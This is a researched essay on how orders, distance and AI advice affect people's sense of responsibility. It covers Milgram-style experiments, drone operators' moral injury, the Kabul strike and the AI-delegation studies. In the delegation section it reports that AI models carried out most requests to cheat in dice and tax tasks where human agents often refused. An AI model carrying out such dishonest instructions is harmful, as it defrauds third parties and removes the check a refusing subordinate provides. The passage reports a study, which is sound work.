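Ethics rules now prevent an exact repeat of Milgram's experiment. Burger stopped his participants at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out, because most of Milgram's participants who passed that point had gone on to the end. Burger found that 70% were willing to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's matching version. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) used a machine with ten switches that also ended at 150 volts, and 90% of the 80 participants pressed all ten. So obedience has not disappeared, but neither study can show how many people would now go to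 450 volts.

### Measuring agency with a clock

People who have just hurt a stranger have a reason to understate how responsible they feel, so many psychologists prefer an indirect measure called intentional binding. A volunteer presses a key whenever she likes, a tone follows after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and she estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when the experimenter moves their finger. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action*, an account by researchers who study this effect, traces it to a 2002 experiment at University College London. According to *Methodological Factors Involved in the Study of Temporal Binding*, people also did not perceive the action and the tone as closer together when magnetic stimulation of the brain triggered the movement.

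If a volunteer estimates a 500-millisecond delay as 400 milliseconds after choosing freely but 460 after following an order, researchers infer that she felt less like the cause of the tone when she was under orders. The measure is attractive because a person who wants to avoid blame can easily lower a responsibility rating, but is unlikely to know that giving a longer estimate would help her case.

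### Shocks given freely and under orders

In 2016 Caspar and colleagues combined this measure with a version of Milgram's experiment that used no deception. Volunteers came in pairs and took turns as agent and victim, so they knew what they were doing to each other. In some trials the agent chose whether to earn five pence by taking money from the victim or by giving her a painful shock. In others the experimenter stood beside the agent and told her which key to press. A tone followed every key press.

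The table gives the results together with those of the 2018 study, in which another volunteer gave the orders. Delays are in milliseconds, and longer estimates imply a weaker sense of agency.

| Experiment | People | Estimated delay, free / ordered | Felt responsibility, free / ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, first experiment | 58 | 370 / 437 | Not asked |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, second experiment | 20 | 366 / 425 | 87% / 35% |
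| Caspar and colleagues, 2018, first experiment | 35 | 437 / 487 | 89% / 41% |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2018, second experiment | 31 | 372 / 413 | 83% / 37% |

When people followed orders, their felt responsibility fell by about half each time but did not vanish. In the second 2016 experiment, people rated their responsibility at only 18% when the experimenter pushed their finger onto the key, half the rating they gave when they obeyed an order. The delay estimates did not distinguish these two cases. The brain's electrical response to the tone was also weaker under orders than after a free choice, as if people took in less of their action's result.

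The longer delays appeared whether the order was to hurt the victim or to leave her alone, so people weren't simply distancing themselves from something unpleasant. Caspar and colleagues add that a weaker sense of agency does not justify the excuse of "only obeying orders", which the law treats as a separate question.

All the participants in the 2016 study were female students, and they always chose freely before they took orders. *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action and results*, a study from Utrecht University, varied the order. It tested 42 people online with recorded instructions, and they only took money from a "victim" who was working with the researchers. Participants perceived 370 milliseconds between their action and its result when they followed orders, and 348 when they chose freely. This difference was smaller than in the 2016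 study, and it did not depend on which condition came first. The researchers did not check whether participants believed that the victim was real.

In the 2018 study, commanders who were free to decide rated their responsibility at 82% in the first experiment and 90% in the second. But they judged the delay to be about the same whether they had ordered the shock or merely watched somebody else choose it, so the delay estimates gave no sign that giving orders made them feel more responsible. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders know they *should* feel responsible and answer accordingly. Alternatively, the delay measure may depend on pressing the key that produces the tone, and so miss the kind of responsibility people have when they act through others.

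### Soldiers and civilians

In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) repeated the shock experiment at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, this time including people who take orders for a living. Orders lengthened the estimated delay for 39 civilian students (d = 0.61, a medium effect), but 38 first-year officer cadets gave much the same estimates whether they chose freely or obeyed. In a second study, the difference was again absent in 28 first-year cadets, and also in 27 privates. However, 30 senior cadets, who had trained for about five years and reached the rank of lieutenant, showed an effect about as large as the civilians'.

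Caspar and colleagues conclude that life in a hierarchy weakens the sense of agency even when people are free to choose, and that training officers to answer for their actions may restore it. Their scores don't easily support the first conclusion, because they rescaled each person's estimates around that person's own average. A cadet who gives similar estimates when following orders and when choosing freely scores near zero in both conditions, however strong or weak his sense of agency is overall. The scores can show that orders made less difference to junior cadets, but they can't easily show that those cadets felt less agency when they were free. The evidence for the second conclusion is thin, because the study compared different people at different stages and did not follow anyone through training.

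A brain-imaging study by Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025) found no such divide. Participants chose freely or followed orders to give a mild shock, both as the person who acted and as a commander. The sample was 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians, according to Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*. Following orders reduced the sense of agency in both roles. Activity in several brain regions varied with this effect, but the scans showed no difference between cadets and civilians after correction for many comparisons. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The cadets were also future officers, and Axel Cleeremans, one of the researchers, said in BIAL Foundation's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* (2025) that people who merely carry out orders might respond differently.

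Officer cadets and civilians do seem to behave differently under orders. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025) found that 53 cadets refused less often than 56 civilians when ordered to shock someone.

### Does the clock measure agency at all?

Some researchers doubt that intentional binding has anything to do with intentions. NeuroBanter describes a virtual-reality experiment by Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues (2019). In one condition, volunteers pressed a virtual button themselves. In another, they kept still but saw the virtual hand press it and felt a touch on their finger. The delay between the press and the tone that followed seemed equally compressed in both conditions, although people felt much more agency when they had really moved. Suzuki's team concluded that people perceive any two events as closer together in time when one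 seems to cause the other, no matter who caused them.

Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, attribute the difference in time estimates to the procedure. Most studies compare a trial in which people act with one in which they don't, and moving can change how people perceive time. The researchers therefore had participants press a key in both conditions. In one, the press changed the colour of a symbol on a screen. In the other, the symbols kept changing colour anyway, so the press seemed to make no difference. Participants felt responsible only in the first condition, but their estimates of the delay did not differ between the two.

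The studies of orders are less exposed to this criticism, since people pressed a key themselves whether they were free or under orders. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) make this defence in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*. They also made the two conditions more alike by starting every trial with a recorded voice, which told the participant either what to do or that she could decide. Among 25 people in a brain scanner, orders had no effect on binding, although felt responsibility fell by more than 60%. Among another 25 people outside the scanner, binding differed by 16 milliseconds between the conditions, a small effect (d = 0.18). The experimenter was not in the room with the people being scanned, which may have weakened the orders. Milgram's participants disobeyed much more often when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone.

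Across these studies, the gap in delay estimates tended to shrink as the comparison became fairer. It was about 60 milliseconds in 2016, 41 in the 2018 experiment where an instruction appeared on the screen in both conditions, 21 in the Utrecht replication and 16 in 2021. The settings also differed in other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive. The best-supported finding is that people who follow orders say they feel much less responsible. The delay estimates are some evidence, though not conclusive, that they mean it.

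### When a robot gives the orders

A few experiments have replaced the person in charge with a machine. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba had 27 people rename computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes, while an experimenter urged anyone who wanted to stop to carry on. When the experimenter was human, 86% kept going to the end. A small humanoid robot got 46% to do so, even though the task was pointless and the robot had no power over them.

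Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues (2023) used a humanoid robot as the experimenter in the ten-switch version of Milgram's procedure, and 90% of participants pressed every switch, the same share as with a human experimenter. But a robot in a university laboratory has the university's authority behind it, and participants may reasonably assume that a scientist has approved its instructions.

The two experiments above measured obedience, whereas *When robots tell you what to do* (Barlas, 2019) measured the sense of agency. Participants pressed keys that produced harmless tones or pictures, either choosing the key themselves or taking instructions from a person or a robot. Their ratings of control and their estimates of the delay between keypress and outcome both indicated less agency when they were instructed, and it made little difference whether a person or a robot gave the instructions. Since nobody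 got hurt, the experiment can't show whether people would shift the blame for an injury onto a robot.

### From an order to a recommendation

Most military and police AI makes recommendations, which an analyst is formally free to ignore, whereas a soldier who ignores a lawful order can expect punishment.

The second 2018 experiment comes close to testing this difference. The commander pressed a key, and an instruction to give a shock or not to give one appeared on the agent's screen. The agent sometimes had to obey and sometimes could choose for herself. The wording was the same in both cases, but agents rated their responsibility at 37% when they had to obey and 83% when they could refuse, which they did about a third of the time. So an instruction need not weaken felt responsibility much if the person believes she can reject it.

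A "reject" button is not enough to make people believe they can refuse. In pilot tests by Tricoche and colleagues, people in a scanner never disobeyed, so the researchers added a sentence saying outright that participants did not have to follow instructions. If an analyst's unit expects 200 approvals a day and questions him about every refusal, his software's recommendations may work much like orders, and 37% is then the better guide. Software has no rank, but its recommendations could still lower his sense of responsibility. In the 2018 study, a fellow student's orders were enough to lower felt responsibility, and in the 2020 study, it made no difference to the delay estimates whether an army officer or a civilian gave the orders.

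People who are free to refuse an order can still hide behind it. In the same 2018 experiment, victims could not tell whether the agent or the commander had decided on a shock. Agents who were free to choose gave 36 shocks in 60 trials, compared with 31 when the same people were commanders. In the first experiment, where everyone could hear who had decided, people gave slightly fewer shocks as free agents than as commanders. Caspar and colleagues had not predicted this difference, but they suggest that agents hid behind the commander's instruction. An officer who approves an AI's recommendation to kill someone is in a similar position, because the victim's family can't tell whether he read the file.

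Experiments on orders are less useful for predicting how people respond to software whose advice they want. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) found that people felt less responsible when they worked with an AI, while their implicit sense of agency rose in morally difficult situations.

The biggest difference from the laboratory is that a scoring system can't feel responsible. When the volunteers in 2018 felt less responsible, the commander who had given the order reported feeling responsible instead. If the analyst thinks the software chose the baker, somebody else has to feel responsible for the choice. The most likely candidates are the commander who put the system into use and the minister who accepted its error rate, neither of whom has ever seen the baker's file.

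## Does killing at a distance weaken the sense of responsibility?

Milgram's participants obeyed less often when they were close to the person they were hurting. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports the same pattern from a new analysis of his data. Many writers on war expect the same of killing. The moral-distance thesis holds that the further people are from their victims, the easier they find it to kill them and the less responsible they feel afterwards.

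Dave Grossman, a retired US Army psychologist, made the best-known case that distance weakens the sense of responsibility in his book *On Killing* (1995). He argues that most people strongly resist killing someone, even to save their own lives, and that distance helps them overcome this resistance. Bomber crews in the Second World War could tell themselves that they weren't trying to kill anyone in particular. Some of Grossman's evidence is shaky. He relied partly on the army historian S.L.A. Marshall, who claimed that most American riflemen in that war never fired at the enemy, but later historians found little sign that Marshall had collected the data to support this.

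### Three kinds of distance

"Distance" can mean how far away the victim is, how much of the victim the killer sees, or how many people and steps lie between a decision and a death. For most of the history of air warfare, attackers saw less as they moved further away. Peter Lee's *The Distance Paradox* traces how this changed with the Reaper, an armed drone that crews fly by satellite from bases in Nevada or Lincolnshire.

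| Weapon | Distance from the target | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| British fighter plane, 1918 | About 100 yards | Pieces falling off the enemy aircraft |
| Allied bomber, Second World War | Up to about 25,000 feet | A burning city |
| Storm Shadow cruise missile, 2003 | Up to more than 500 kilometres | Little or nothing, since the missile follows a programmed route |
| Reaper drone, from 2007 | Thousands of miles | Individual people on video, sometimes for weeks |

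Lee says that a Reaper crew at full zoom now sees its target about as well as a fighter pilot did from 100 yards in 1918. Early critics of drones missed this when they wrote of a "Playstation mentality" and assumed that operators saw only blips on a screen.

The number of people involved has also grown. The fighter pilot of 1918 found his target and shot it down himself. A Reaper has a pilot, a sensor operator who controls the camera and an intelligence coordinator. Another officer authorises the strike, and analysts elsewhere may be watching the same video. A Reaper crew is very far from its victims and shares the decision with many others, but it sees the victims clearly.

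Being several steps away from a death doesn't always protect people from guilt. Claude Eatherly checked the weather over Hiroshima before another plane dropped the atomic bomb. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz describe the immense guilt he felt over this relatively minor role. Paul Tibbets, who flew the plane that dropped the bomb, said he slept well. Two men can't settle the matter, but their reactions are the reverse of what we would expect if being further removed from a killing weakened the sense of responsibility.

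### Killing ladybirds by video link

In 2017, Abraham Rutchick and colleagues at California State University, Northridge asked volunteers to kill ladybirds, since psychologists can't ask them to kill people. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that each of 317 students received ten ladybirds in plastic capsules and a machine that appeared to grind them up but actually left them unharmed. The students were told to kill at least two, supposedly to test the machine, and could kill all ten.

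Some students sat two feet from the machine. The rest operated it remotely and could see and hear it over a video link. Half of the remote group believed the machine was on the other side of the country.

The remote students killed more ladybirds, but those who thought the machine was across the country did not kill significantly more than those who thought it was nearby. Rutchick's team concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance, which counts against the simplest version of the thesis. The remote students killed more even though they could watch what they were doing, which suggests that a video feed does not fully make up for not being there.

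This experiment differs greatly from a drone strike, whose operator may have spent weeks watching the target take their children to school. The researchers measured how many insects people killed, which isn't the same as how responsible they felt. According to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), students who killed more reported fewer negative emotions. Killing may have become easier with practice, or the students who minded least may have killed the most.

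### What drone crews see

Lee interviewed 90 members of Britain's Reaper community between 2016 and 2018. The incidents that affected them most involved death or serious injury that they had caused or could only watch. One sensor operator had spent three days canoeing and abseiling with children from his local school. Eighteen hours after he got home, he was at work watching someone behead a prisoner, unable to stop it.

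Pilots of manned aircraft usually leave soon after they drop a bomb, but drone crews have to keep the camera on the target. They may see survivors carry away the wounded and gather bodies into blankets, as *The War You Never Leave* (2025) describes. They have often watched the same person for a long time before the strike. Lee cites two writers on remote warfare, Blair and House, who argue that a crew's closeness to a target depends on how sharp the image is and how long they watch. A former commander at the Nevada base put the distance at 18 inches, which is roughly how far an operator sits from the screen.

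Lee's interviews show that people can be badly shaken by what they see from thousands of miles away, but not how often this happens. Researchers have mostly tried to measure that by counting cases of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive a traumatic event, avoid reminders of it and stay constantly on edge.

Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared 709 US Air Force drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft, using records from 2003 to 2011. *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes no Matter What Type of Aircraft* (Psychiatric News, 2013) reports that the two groups had similar rates across 12 mental health outcomes. If distance protected people, the drone pilots should have done better than pilots who fly over the battlefield. Otto had expected the drone pilots to do worse, according to Kelly in *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*.

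Medical records probably miss many cases, because a pilot who gets a psychiatric diagnosis can lose permission to fly. Stigma may also contribute, since people interviewed for *A Playstation Mentality to Killing* (2024) thought that drone pilots' distance from the battlefield made others more likely to stigmatise their problems. Anonymous surveys give higher figures. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues surveyed 1,084 Air Force drone operators for *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (2014), and 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD, compared with fewer than 1% in medical records. That was still well below the 10 to 18% found among troops returning from deployment. About half of those invited didn't respond, and nobody knows whether they were better or worse off than those who did.

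Other studies are more reassuring. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, followed 678,548 enlisted soldiers, including 2,856 who had served as drone operators. They adjusted for age, combat experience and other differences, and found that the operators' rate of new PTSD diagnoses was 34% lower than that of other soldiers. But Army operators do a lot of reconnaissance, and only some of them fly armed drones. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, found no clinical PTSD among 41 Israeli operators, but at the American rate of 4.3%, a group that small would have only about two cases on average.

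Air Force medical records from 2003 to 2019 show that drone pilots had a lower rate of PTSD diagnoses than airmen in other jobs, while the sensor operators and intelligence coordinators who work with them had a rate 32% higher. Since they are all equally far from the target, distance can't explain the difference. Pilots may be more resilient to begin with, or less willing to report symptoms because they want to keep flying.

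### Moral injury

PTSD is a poor measure of how responsible drone operators feel. Its symptoms centre on fear, so rates may be low only because an operator in Nevada is in no danger. High rates may reflect horrors that other people committed.

Moral injury is more closely tied to a sense of responsibility than PTSD is. It is lasting psychological harm from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates a person's deeply held moral beliefs. Its typical signs are guilt, shame and a loss of trust. A soldier whose convoy is ambushed may develop PTSD without thinking he did anything wrong, whereas an operator who kills a child by mistake may suffer moral injury although she was never at risk.

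Two studies of drone personnel link their distress to feeling responsible. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covered 715 people in the US Air Force who had watched at least one traumatic event live. Of these, 6.15% met the criteria for PTSD. Those who had more often felt partly responsible for the death or injury of bystanders were more likely to meet the criteria. Seeing enemy forces kill civilians and working more than 50 hours a week also predicted symptoms.

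Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, measured moral injury directly in about 370 people. Moral injury had especially strong links to on-screen events that involved non-combatants or made the viewer feel responsible. These links were strongest for distress at what people had witnessed, so some of that distress probably concerned other people's actions. The researchers give no figure for how common moral injury is, and they warn that those with the worst experiences may already have left the service. According to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, Congress has ordered the Pentagon to study both conditions in drone crews and the intelligence staff who support them.

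So people can feel responsible for deaths on another continent, which means distance does not always remove the sense of responsibility. It might still weaken it, because none of these studies compared how responsible drone crews and infantry felt for similar deaths.

### Kabul, August 2021

People can make deadly mistakes even when they watch a target themselves, as a well-documented American strike in Kabul shows. On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later an American Reaper drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a residential courtyard. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family. Seven of the dead were children.

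People, not AI, had selected the target. Intelligence reports had warned of another attack involving a white Corolla, and drone crews followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. They watched him visit a building that analysts associated with Islamic State and load containers they took for explosives. The containers probably held water. The commander of the unit running the strikes had the authority to approve one, and did so because he believed a bombing was imminent.

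The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the *New York Times* published an investigation. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, said he was "fully responsible". The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the strike and found confirmation bias, poor communication and errors in carrying out procedures, but no violation of the law of war. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, although Said thought someone watching live could easily have missed it.

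Said left discipline to the commanders. McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, the head of US Special Operations Command, recommended no punishments. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice that December, so the military disciplined nobody, even though a general had taken full responsibility. Anyone who blames AI for a similar outcome in a later strike would also need to explain why it happened in this one.

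The Kabul strike also suggests that seeing a victim clearly does not necessarily make an operator more careful, though it may make her feel worse afterwards. The crews watched Ahmadi for hours, but they were looking for a bomber and interpreted what they saw accordingly. They were probably not unusual. In five studies, Danielson et al. (2024) found that people tend to assume that unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies, which makes them less concerned about killing those bystanders.

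### When software does the watching

In the invented strike chain, nobody watches the baker. The analyst sees a score and a summary, and the approving officer sees a map. They may be twenty miles from his house, far closer than a Reaper crew, but they have never seen his face. In that respect they are more like a bomber crew over a city, although they know their target's name.

If Blair and House are right that closeness depends on the image and the time spent watching, officers who approve scores should feel less responsible than Reaper crews. This is an inference, because the studies of drone crews did not compare people who had watched a target with people who had picked one from a list. Alexander (2025) says in *Conscientious Centaurs* that drone crews are so far the only source of data on moral distress and new military technology.

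In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a fighter pilot who supervises several AI-controlled drones. The AI quickly gives him a list of targets, including a civilian aircraft that it has wrongly labelled a threat. He may miss the error in the rush, or trust the list because he has no time to do anything else. Enemark thinks this would weaken the pilot's capacity to be morally responsible for the attack, even though he formally chose the target.

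Letting software watch the video could also save lives. If it had checked every frame for children, it might have noticed the one in Kabul. But if analysts had told it to look for white Corollas leaving suspicious buildings, it might have given Ahmadi a high score, and an officer who saw only the score would have had even less reason to doubt it.

Some people would welcome weaker feelings of responsibility, given what drone crews go through. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, suggests that fewer soldiers would suffer moral injury if machines did the killing, though he worries about what sort of people we would become. Alexander, a US Navy officer, doubts that machines would spare soldiers that injury. He thinks operators may come to feel responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, especially if it breaks the law of war.

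Alexander offers several reasons. A commander can feel responsible for a crime by a marine whom she trained and sent out, although she didn't control what he did. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named their bomb-disposal robots and sometimes held something like a funeral when one was destroyed, so they may also identify with a robot that kills. Alexander also borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would expect the driver to feel terrible, and we might think less of him if he didn't. Someone who launched an autonomous weapon might feel the same way about a death they neither chose nor could have prevented.

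Alexander calls this a theoretical exploration, and its discussion of robots is the weakest part. A soldier can grieve for a machine that protected him without feeling guilty about what another machine does. The lorry driver is a better comparison, but he was there when the child died. An officer who approves a score and never learns who was in the house is more like the clerk who mistyped the arrest warrant and felt nothing. If the officer watches the video of the strike, he may feel dreadful about the baker's children, but that feeling comes too late to save them and can only help the next person on the list.

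## Do people feel less responsible when an AI advises or acts for them?

When an officer approves a target recommended by an AI, the AI has selected the target before he decides. Several research teams have recently tested how this affects people, mostly by having volunteers use an AI and then asking how responsible they felt.

*Bad machines corrupt good morals* (Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) lists four roles AI can play in a decision: role model, advisor, partner and delegate. AI that gives an analyst a score is an advisor, AI that flies drones alongside a pilot is a partner, and software that sends out penalty letters for a benefits official is a delegate. The experiments cover these three roles, and their results are mixed.

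### Advice to fire

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, asked 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators. Each cadet saw a grid representing a radar display. Grey cells were groups of ten allied soldiers, and in two thirds of the trials a white cell was an enemy. An enemy left alone would kill five allies. Attacking would kill the enemy, but in the difficult trials it might also hit 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby. The chance of hitting them ranged from 10% to 50%, depending on how close they were.

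Suppose 20 allies are far enough away that the chance of hitting them is 10%. Attacking would then kill two allies on average, while holding fire would lead to five allied deaths, so attacking is better. If the same 20 are right next to the enemy, attacking would kill ten on average, and the cadet should hold fire.

Each cadet completed 45 trials at each of three levels of support. At the lowest level, he could click on the enemy to highlight the danger zone around it. At the middle level, the system also showed the risk to allies on a coloured scale. At the highest level, it replaced the scale with a "yes" or "no" recommendation, based on which choice would lead to fewer allied deaths on average. The cadets did not know how the system reached its recommendations.

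After each level, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100. Their ratings averaged 84 at the lowest level, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. Both kinds of support lowered them significantly, but the difference between 72 and 59 was not quite significant.

The differences between these numbers look larger than they are because the midpoint of the scale is zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, the numbers would be about 92, 86 and 79. The recommendation therefore lowered felt responsibility by 13 points on such a scale, compared with about 50 for orders in the experiments by Caspar and colleagues. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but the smaller drop fits the earlier finding that an instruction has little effect on people who believe they can reject it.

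The cadets' behaviour and their perception of time changed less than their ratings. Neither the share of trials in which they attacked nor intentional binding, the measure of agency based on perceived delays, differed significantly between the levels. The recommendation did slightly affect their choices. They picked the option with the lowest expected losses 95.8% of the time with the recommendation, 92.6% with the risk scale and 94.1% with neither. They barely needed help, and Salatino and colleagues suspect that the losses were too easy to work out.

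The researchers also report a programming flaw that may have spread the time delays unevenly between easy and difficult trials, which casts doubt on their finding that binding was weaker in the difficult trials. But every level of support used the same mix of delays, so the flaw can't explain why support had no effect on binding. A bigger weakness is that 31 people gave only three ratings each. Because they all tried every level of support, some may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

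### Aggressive, cautious and rushed

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, the same team then had cadets do a similar task without an AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The advice influenced their decisions in the difficult trials, and they felt less responsible with either AI than without one. The drop with the conservative AI suggests that people don't use an AI only as an excuse for killing. Orders to spare a victim had also weakened the sense of agency.

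Time pressure also matters, because analysts rarely have as long as they would like. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 seconds or 4 seconds to decide on an attack. The scenarios now included civilians and infrastructure, and participants saw a picture of the outcome before they rated their responsibility. On the scale from −100 to 100, their ratings averaged 75 without AI and 69 with it. The shorter deadline lowered the average from 73 to 71.

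Both effects were statistically significant but tiny. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI lowered felt responsibility by three points and the deadline lowered it by about one. The AI may have mattered less here than in the pilot because participants studied each scenario before they saw its advice, and so had time to start forming their own view. The team did not test this explanation by changing the order, but if it is right, an agency could preserve some felt responsibility by having analysts read the file before they see the score.

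In *Split-Second Decisions*, an experiment with a similar drone task, the AI's advice was sometimes obviously wrong. Participants again felt less responsible when the AI advised them, especially under time pressure, but they seemed to "recalibrate" when its recommendation was wrong. A visible mistake may remind people that the decision is theirs, but the baker's file contained no such mistake.

### A partner called Bobby

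An AI partner can make people feel less in control even when it does nothing. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense*, had people watch a growing circle and press the space bar to stop it. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if the circle turned red. They played some rounds alone and others with "Bobby", a smiling emoji introduced as an artificial partner that could also stop the circle. Bobby was really a simple program set to act on 30% of rounds.

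The researchers counted only the rounds in which the participant pressed the key and stopped the circle, so the action and result were the same with or without Bobby. Participants still felt less in control with Bobby because he could have acted instead. In the first experiment, 123 people rated their control over the outcome at 69 out of 100 when they played alone and 63 with Bobby. In the second, 102 people gave ratings of 72 and 62.

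In some rounds of the second experiment, Bobby only watched. People then rated their control at 70, about the same as when they were alone. So having a partner who could step in lowered their ratings, not just having company.

Intentional binding moved in the opposite direction. Participants held down a key for as long as they thought had passed between stopping the circle and seeing it change colour. A shorter estimate is supposed to mean a stronger sense of agency. In the first experiment, participants reproduced 98% of the true delay when alone and 91% with Bobby. In the second, they reproduced 89% and 84%. Both differences were small, and the evidence for the first was weak. When Bobby only watched in the second experiment, the figure was 87%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two. The evidence that binding depends on what Bobby can do is therefore much weaker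 than the evidence that the ratings do.

### Why the ratings and the clock disagree

Ratings of control fell in both the drone pilot study and the study with Bobby, but binding stayed the same in the first and grew stronger in the second. Le and colleagues think the two measures reflect different processes. When people rate their control, they think about the whole situation, including what others could have done. Binding reflects a more automatic link in the brain between an action and its effect. That link may grow stronger with Bobby because pressing the key is more of a choice when a person could leave him to stop the circle than when they are playing alone and have to stop it themselves.

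If this is right, an officer could know that he launched the strike and still honestly say that it was only partly his decision. Telling him "you pressed the button" would not change his mind, because he never doubted that he pressed it.

A simpler possibility is that binding only measures whether people think one event caused another, as its critics argue. A cadet's key press causes the tone whether or not an AI recommended it, so advice shouldn't affect binding, and in the drone pilot study it didn't. But this explanation can't easily account for the Bobby experiments, where participants also caused the result in both conditions.

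Salatino and colleagues cite a flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues (2012) in which binding weakened as automation increased. Perhaps binding weakens when a machine takes over the work but not when it only makes suggestions. If so, the measure would reveal little about people who approve recommendations, because they always press the button themselves.

Some people may lower their ratings to avoid blame, but the cadets may simply have been describing what happened. They had little to be ashamed of, and their ratings also fell when the AI was cautious. If a system does your arithmetic, it is reasonable to say that the decision was a little less your own work. A researcher would record that answer as a drop in felt responsibility, even if the person meant nothing more by it and was not evading anything.

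People might also share responsibility with a machine only if it seems like somebody. Le and colleagues describe an experiment by Ciardo and colleagues (2020) in which people had to stop a balloon from bursting. They felt less in control with a robot partner than alone, much as they did with a human partner, but a mechanical pump didn't have this effect. However, the system in the drone pilot study had no name or face and only highlighted "yes" or "no".

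### Asking a machine to cheat

People who delegate don't have to press the button themselves. Researchers who study delegation usually measure what people do instead of asking how they feel, and they use small sums of money as the stakes because they can't have volunteers make real lethal decisions.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people roll a die ten times in private and report the results. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so an honest person made about 35 cents and someone who always reported a six made 60. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it, instructing it in one of three ways.

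| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | State which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Choose one of three sets of past reports to train it on | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

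A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the discomfort of seeing yourself as dishonest when you cheat. Someone who cheats by writing rules has to spell out the lie, such as "if I roll a two, report a six", while someone using the dial only turns it towards profit and the machine produces the false reports. A commander who asks a targeting system for more names each day is in a similar position to the person using the dial, because he never has to write a rule saying that a cousin's old phone number is enough to justify killing someone.

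Some of the difference may come from the number of options each method offered. A person choosing at random would pick the honest set of examples one time in three, but would set the dial fully to accuracy only one time in seven. The main results held when the researchers compared the numbers each method led to instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, so the way they counted half-way settings can't be the whole explanation.

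Vagueness can't be the whole explanation either. Honesty fell from 95% to about 75% when people wrote explicit rules for a machine, which the researchers had not expected. These participants had to spell out every lie, but they were still more willing to have a machine tell it than to tell it themselves.

The experiments with dials and training examples did not include human agents, so they can't show that delegating to machines leads to more cheating than delegating to people. A sales manager can also set a goal without specifying the means, by telling her staff to hit a target, whatever it takes. To make the comparison, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a person and an AI. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for people and those for machines.

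A further experiment used a tax declaration task instead of dice rolls. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, knowing that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. They intended human agents to declare 85.0% of their earnings and machines 82.9%. That difference is statistically significant, but other people who read the instructions saw no difference between those for humans and those for machines. If people do feel freer to ask a machine, in words, to cheat, the effect is small.

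The human agents, however, often refused. They carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI models carried out about 95% of such requests in the dice experiment and 60% in the tax experiment. The models, which included GPT-4, dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But delegating to AI can do harm in this way even if the person giving the instructions feels as responsible as before. A human subordinate might feel responsible and refuse, and an agency that replaces him with software loses that possibility unless someone builds refusal into the software.

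The figures for honesty measure behavior, not felt responsibility. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers. People with a dial behaved as if the lie were less their own, but it is unknown whether they felt that way.

### Handing over a choice between children

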